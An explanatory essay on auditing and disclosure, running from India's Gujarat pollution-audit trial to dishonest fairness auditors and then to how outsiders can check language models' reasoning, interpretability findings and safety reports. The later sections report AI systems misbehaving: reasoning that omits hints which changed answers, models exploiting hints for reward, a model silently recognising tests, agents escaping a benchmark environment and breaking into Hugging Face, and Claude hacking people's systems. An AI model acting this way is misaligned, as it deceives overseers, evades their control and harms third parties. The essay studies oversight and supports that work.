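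Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to submit yearly audits based on three visits. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

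- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

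The researchers also had the colleges repeat some of the ordinary audits to measure how honest they were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73 percent of plants, which made the plants look lawful but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as lawful.

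The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the trial. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

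The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The dirtiest plants appear to have improved most, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of this average fall also comes from a few control plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

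Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but it began at the same time for every plant in the new system. The researchers also explain why single measures could fail. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can still win an auditor business, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, an assigned auditor can collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

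Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once. A regulator that never penalised developers could not expect the same effect from honest audits of their models.

### Would it work for explanations?

A regulator could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay a levy into a central fund, and the regulator would assign auditors and have a second team repeat a fifth of the audits. The Commission's rules for general-purpose models already do some of this. The Commission chooses the experts and, when judging their independence, must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. But the rules don't require anyone to repeat an expert's work.

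Back-checks worked in Gujarat because two teams could measure the same chimney. Two auditors who explain the same credit decision can honestly get different charts, so the regulator would first have to specify the method, settings and reference data. Estimates of the gap in approval rates between men and women also vary by chance. If two auditors each sample 200 men and 200 women, and the lender approves about half of them, their estimates can differ by 14 percentage points. A regulator that paid auditors by how well these estimates matched would mostly reward luck. It should instead have the second team repeat the same cases on the same model, and require an explanation for any difference.

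This would expose lazy or corrupt auditors but not a lender that deceives both teams. If its model gives innocuous answers on artificial cases, the back-checkers will get the same false SHAP chart as the auditors. Gujarat's plants could similarly run their filters on the day of an ordinary audit, because they knew the date, but they didn't know when the back-checkers would come. The second team should likewise send the model questions that the lender can't recognise as part of an audit.

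The larger difference is the amount at stake. The trial covered small and medium-sized plants, and an audit cost about $900. Suppose an auditor loses its licence, worth €500,000, whenever a back-check exposes a false report on a credit model. If back-checks cover 20 percent of audits and expose 90 percent of the false reports they cover, the auditor's expected loss from a false report is €90,000. A lender that would gain €10 million from the report could easily pay the auditor more than that. The regulator would have to back-check far more often, or add heavy penalties for the lender and for the auditor's staff.

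A system like Gujarat's also needs enough qualified auditors to assign at random. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted to take part than it needed. If only three or four firms can audit a complicated model, a developer can guess who might be assigned and build friendly relationships with all of them.

### Auditors who work for the developer

Biswas and colleagues show that using several auditors at once can fail badly as protection against a corrupt one when the auditors share only their totals. In their setting, hospitals, employers or civil-society groups each query a model with their own confidential cases. They then pool the number of people and favourable decisions in each demographic group, and calculate the demographic parity gap from the sums. The auditors can't check each other's figures because they don't see the cases behind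 them.

In one test, a model that screened online comments had a true gap of 23 percentage points between comments about two religious groups. Twenty honest auditors measured this correctly. When two dishonest auditors joined and submitted invented counts, which didn't require querying the model, the estimated gap fell into the range that counts as fair.

Ignoring auditors with unusual results doesn't solve this, because honest auditors may serve unusual populations. In their system, AUDITOPUS, Biswas and colleagues instead compare each auditor with its own past. Auditors report in rounds, with the same number of queries each time. The software measures how far a new report departs from that auditor's earlier ones in standard deviations, $S$, and gives it a weight of

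$$\frac{1}{(1+S)^2}.$$

A report three standard deviations away gets one-sixteenth of full weight. Dishonest auditors in the study reveal themselves by repeatedly changing their numbers to cancel out the honest reports. The defence cut the error in the estimated gap by up to 78 percent on average. Even when 49 percent of auditors were dishonest, no moderately or very unfair model passed as fair. Models just outside the permitted range remained harder to catch, because a small shift is enough to pass them.

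This protection depends on how the dishonest auditors behave. Biswas and colleagues assume that each one works with the company but not with the others, and adjusts its figures every round. If an auditor instead invented plausible counts once and repeated them, its reports would always match its earlier ones, so under the formula they would keep their full weight. Honest auditors' reports would lose some weight because real results vary by chance.

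A back-check would catch that auditor, because it compares the report with the model's answers rather than with the auditor's earlier claims. The regulator could ask each auditor to save its cases and the model's replies. After the auditor has reported, the regulator could pick a fifth of the cases at random and confidentially put them to the model again.

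## Do the same problems arise with large language models?

Developers of large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, explain their models by pointing to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, to research on what happens inside the model, and to reports on their safety tests. They rarely use LIME or SHAP charts.

Feature attribution suits a credit model because the model takes in a few dozen facts and returns one number. A language model may read thousands of words and return several paragraphs, so someone first has to decide which number to explain. SHAP would then divide that number among thousands of words, most of which mean little alone. LIME would delete words at random and produce garbled text, which is the same problem as the impossible applicants. Regulators also want to know different things about language models, such as whether a model would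 help someone make a biological weapon, and a list of the important words in one prompt can't settle that.

If a lender used a language model to decide loans, auditors could still test its decisions directly with the same methods. But the model would also give reasons in plain English, which are easier than a bar chart to mistake for an accurate account of how it reached a decision.

### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

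Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought. They usually can't compare it with the true reasons for an answer, because nobody knows them, so they plant a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards one option, and look at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Faithful reasoning would mention the hint in all of these cases.

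Anthropic used this design in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and details in the question's metadata. Young (2026) recounts the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. In a separate test, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time.

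Both of those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint. The worst model's reasoning mentioned 39.7 percent of the hints that influenced its answers, and the best model's mentioned 89.9 percent. This share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

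A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who sees only the answer gets a much less complete account than an auditor who sees the reasoning.

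A language model that decides loans would probably get the applicant's file from a database, not from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of such information matters. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's views. This information came either in the user's message or from a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

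Around half of the answers followed the user's views. For every model, the reasoning was less likely to record a decision to follow them when the information about those views came through a tool rather than a message, and when the model had to infer it. The difference in recording rates between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. If half of all answers follow the user's views and the reasoning records this for 80 percent of them, then 10 percent of all answers follow those views with no record in the reasoning. If the reasoning records it for only 20 percent, the figure is 40 percent.

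In a loan application, ethnicity would typically reach the model in the least favourable way, through a tool and only by implication, for instance from a name and address. Gema and colleagues tested deference to users' opinions, not discrimination, so their rates may not apply to lending. But the pattern was consistent across all 15 models, which is a reason to expect it in lending too.

An auditor can also catch unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. A model might say that one river is longer than another, then say the reverse when someone swaps the names in the question. As with the bouncer's excuses, each account looks reasonable, but they can't both be true. Models trained to reason at length did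 better but were still not entirely faithful.

### How much can an auditor infer from innocent reasoning?

Suppose that an applicant's ethnicity changes 10 of every 100 loan decisions, and that the reasoning never mentions ethnicity in the other 90. An auditor who reads reasoning without any mention of ethnicity should then draw these conclusions:

| Share of influences that the reasoning mentions | Chance that ethnicity changed a decision whose reasoning doesn't mention it | Chance that the reasoning mentions it in at least one of the ten cases |
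|---|---|---|
| 2% (models trained to exploit hints) | 9.8% | 18% |
| 25% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7.7% | 94% |
| 39% (DeepSeek-R1) | 6.3% | 99% |
| 90% (the best model in Young's test) | 1.1% | almost 100% |

At a disclosure rate of 25 percent, reasoning that doesn't mention ethnicity lowers the estimated chance that ethnicity influenced a given decision only from 10 to 7.7 percent. But an auditor who reads the reasoning for all 100 decisions would very probably find a mention of ethnicity and could then investigate. Like a SHAP chart, written reasoning is therefore useful for finding problems but is weak evidence that there are none.

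The last column assumes that each case has an independent chance of a mention. But a model may mention some influences often and others hardly ever. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. If the model almost never mentioned ethnicity as an influence, the auditor could read thousands of texts and find no mention of it.

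### The developer's choices and the model's omissions

Disclosure theory treats an explanation as something the developer selects. But an honest developer can publish all of a model's written reasoning and still mislead the auditor, because that reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. A fine can deter a developer from hiding evidence, but it can't make the model's account complete unless the developer knows how to train the model to give a complete one.

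Developers do make choices that affect the reasoning, however. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning during training can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text instead of changing what it does. The reasoning would then look innocent, even if the developer had only wanted better behaviour. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because developers treat the details of training as commercially sensitive. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, had already urged developers to consider how their decisions affect this evidence, because it may be fragile.

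The design of the model matters too. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that its reasoning was less useful for overseeing it. The model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Davies and Bearman cite press reports that it has a new architecture that does more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning was still legible and informative. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their work without writing out their reasoning, the written reasoning will cover less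 of that work, even if every sentence in it is true.

The developer also decides who sees the full text. It may have good reasons to withhold the text, which competitors could use to train their own models and which sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These are disclosure costs like those in Verrecchia's model, so an auditor shouldn't treat a refusal to publish as proof of bad results. Some developers have given outsiders access on agreed terms. In a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, companies shared internal models and the full text of the models' reasoning. But developers largely decide whether to grant such access, and outside researchers mostly have to test open-weight models instead.

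### Translating internal activity into words

If written reasoning is incomplete, an auditor could try to read what the model computes. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's method for translating these numbers into English. It uses two further language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both to minimise

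$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $\hat h$ the rebuilt one. If the description leaves out something important, the second model has less to work with, so training favours informative descriptions.

The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The second model may learn to ignore a false sentence, or even to get useful information from it, as someone who knows a friend's habits can learn from the friend's exaggerations. The usual measure of success doesn't test for truth either. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), it is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions include verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't make these claims less frequent.

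The method has nevertheless found things that written reasoning left out. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used it to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to automated auditors trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These auditors outperformed the comparison methods and could succeed even without the model's training data.

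The discovery about Opus 4.6 matters for every safety test because a language model might recognise a test and behave differently without anyone intending it. Its developer could then report the results honestly and still give a false picture of how the model behaves in use. A credit model, by contrast, gives prepared answers to an audit only if its developer builds it to do so.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on tasks closer to an audit, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had silently made something up. They found ways to improve its performance and reduce false claims. All the scores rose early in training, but longer training could lower some of them. The developer's choice of training length therefore also affects what an auditor sees.

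A simpler approach is to examine single neurons, the units that make up a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours that further training had given to open-weight models. Neurons were usually worse at recognising harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search.

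Both leading interpretability groups have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it was moving away from fully reverse-engineering models. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning. Lindsey adds that the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly.

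An outsider also needs the weights to repeat such an analysis. Anthropic released the training code and versions of its tool for popular open models, so anyone can test the method, but outsiders can't check what it found in Claude. The report about Opus 4.6 is still believable, because a company has little reason to invent evidence that its model recognises tests. A statement that the tool had found nothing would be weaker evidence, because readers wouldn't know which activations the company had examined or how often the tool misses a problem.

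Even investigators with unusual access may not get this kind of evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR's report doesn't mention any analysis of the model's activations. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system wasn't running. To test that claim, an outsider would need access to both the monitor and the transcripts.

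### Which results in a safety report can outsiders check?

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Outsiders can repeat a test if the questions are public and the company sells access to the model, states the settings it used, and hasn't changed the model since. They can't repeat a test that uses secret questions, a version of the model without its safeguards, or the model's full written reasoning.

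Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about written reasoning. They looked for five things:

- access for qualified outsiders to the full reasoning and to relevant details of the model's design
- a score for how readable the reasoning is
- results from several tests of its faithfulness
- the share of harmful behaviour that a monitor misses
- how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as watch the model's actions

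All three companies fully disclosed the last item and only partly disclosed the other four. Most of the results came from private tests that outsiders would struggle to repeat. The companies also define and measure these properties differently, so their results are hard to compare. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible, because at least one company has reported on each. That is a little optimistic, since no company has yet reported any of the first four in full.

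The companies choose the tests, so good results may reflect selective reporting. When a test is missing from a report, readers also can't tell whether the company left it out or never ran it. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published research on the faithfulness of written reasoning but doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety reports. It may have left out the results for its newest model, or it may not have run the tests on it. This is the uncertainty in Dye's model, in which silence doesn't prove that a developer is hiding bad results.

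Regular reporting reduces that uncertainty. In March 2026 OpenAI became the first developer to report the gain from reading a model's reasoning in a standard system card, and it has done so since. If its next card left this out, readers would know that OpenAI could measure it and would have reason to suspect a bad result. Unraveling may therefore work for a test that a company has reported before, even where it fails for a new one.

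OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra also shows that companies sometimes publish unfavourable results. The report drew criticism from the press and questions from a US senator, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Outsiders learned about the problem through the report, but this didn't give any of them the power to prevent the release.

A company can make its results more credible by announcing a test in advance. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a partial example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method that would find weaknesses in its safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. It said it would compare the two sets of findings. In October it announced that it had met the goal, based on a comparison with bounty findings on its biological weapons safeguards from April to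 September. Stating the comparison first limited Anthropic's freedom to pick a flattering one later. But Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the criterion, and that criterion, whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", leaves much room for interpretation.

Developers also choose how to explain what went wrong. After incidents in which Claude hacked into real people's systems, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from this explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took responsibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The letter may have been an honest mistake. But a misconfiguration can explain how a model got access to a system without explaining why it used that access, and Congress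 couldn't have settled that question without the company's records.

### What the Transparency Index measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities rate developers' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. FoxxeLabs' commentary *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that the overall score fell from 58 to 40 points and treats this as a sign of growing secrecy. Secrecy may explain part of the fall, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had also made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies they had not scored before.

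Companies can influence their scores by helping with the assessment. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models. The Index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A low score could mean that a company disclosed little or that the team missed what it disclosed. The Index also rewards companies for providing information, so a high score doesn't establish that the information is true.

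The Index has also faced a question about its independence. Kevin Klyman, one of its main contributors, took a job at Google in October 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised all the scores by then and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power). The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved, so a company that used none has to disclose that. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require an independent audit, and readers of a summary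 may still be unable to tell whether a missing test was left out or never run.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on outside checks, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risks, though the public may get only a summary. They must also bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed. The Commission can demand access to the models to check the results itself.

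Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour this kind of private disclosure. Such disclosure protects trade secrets and dangerous details, and a regulator with the full report can ask why a test is missing. Outside researchers and the public can't do the same, because they don't know whether the company withheld a missing result from everyone or only from them.
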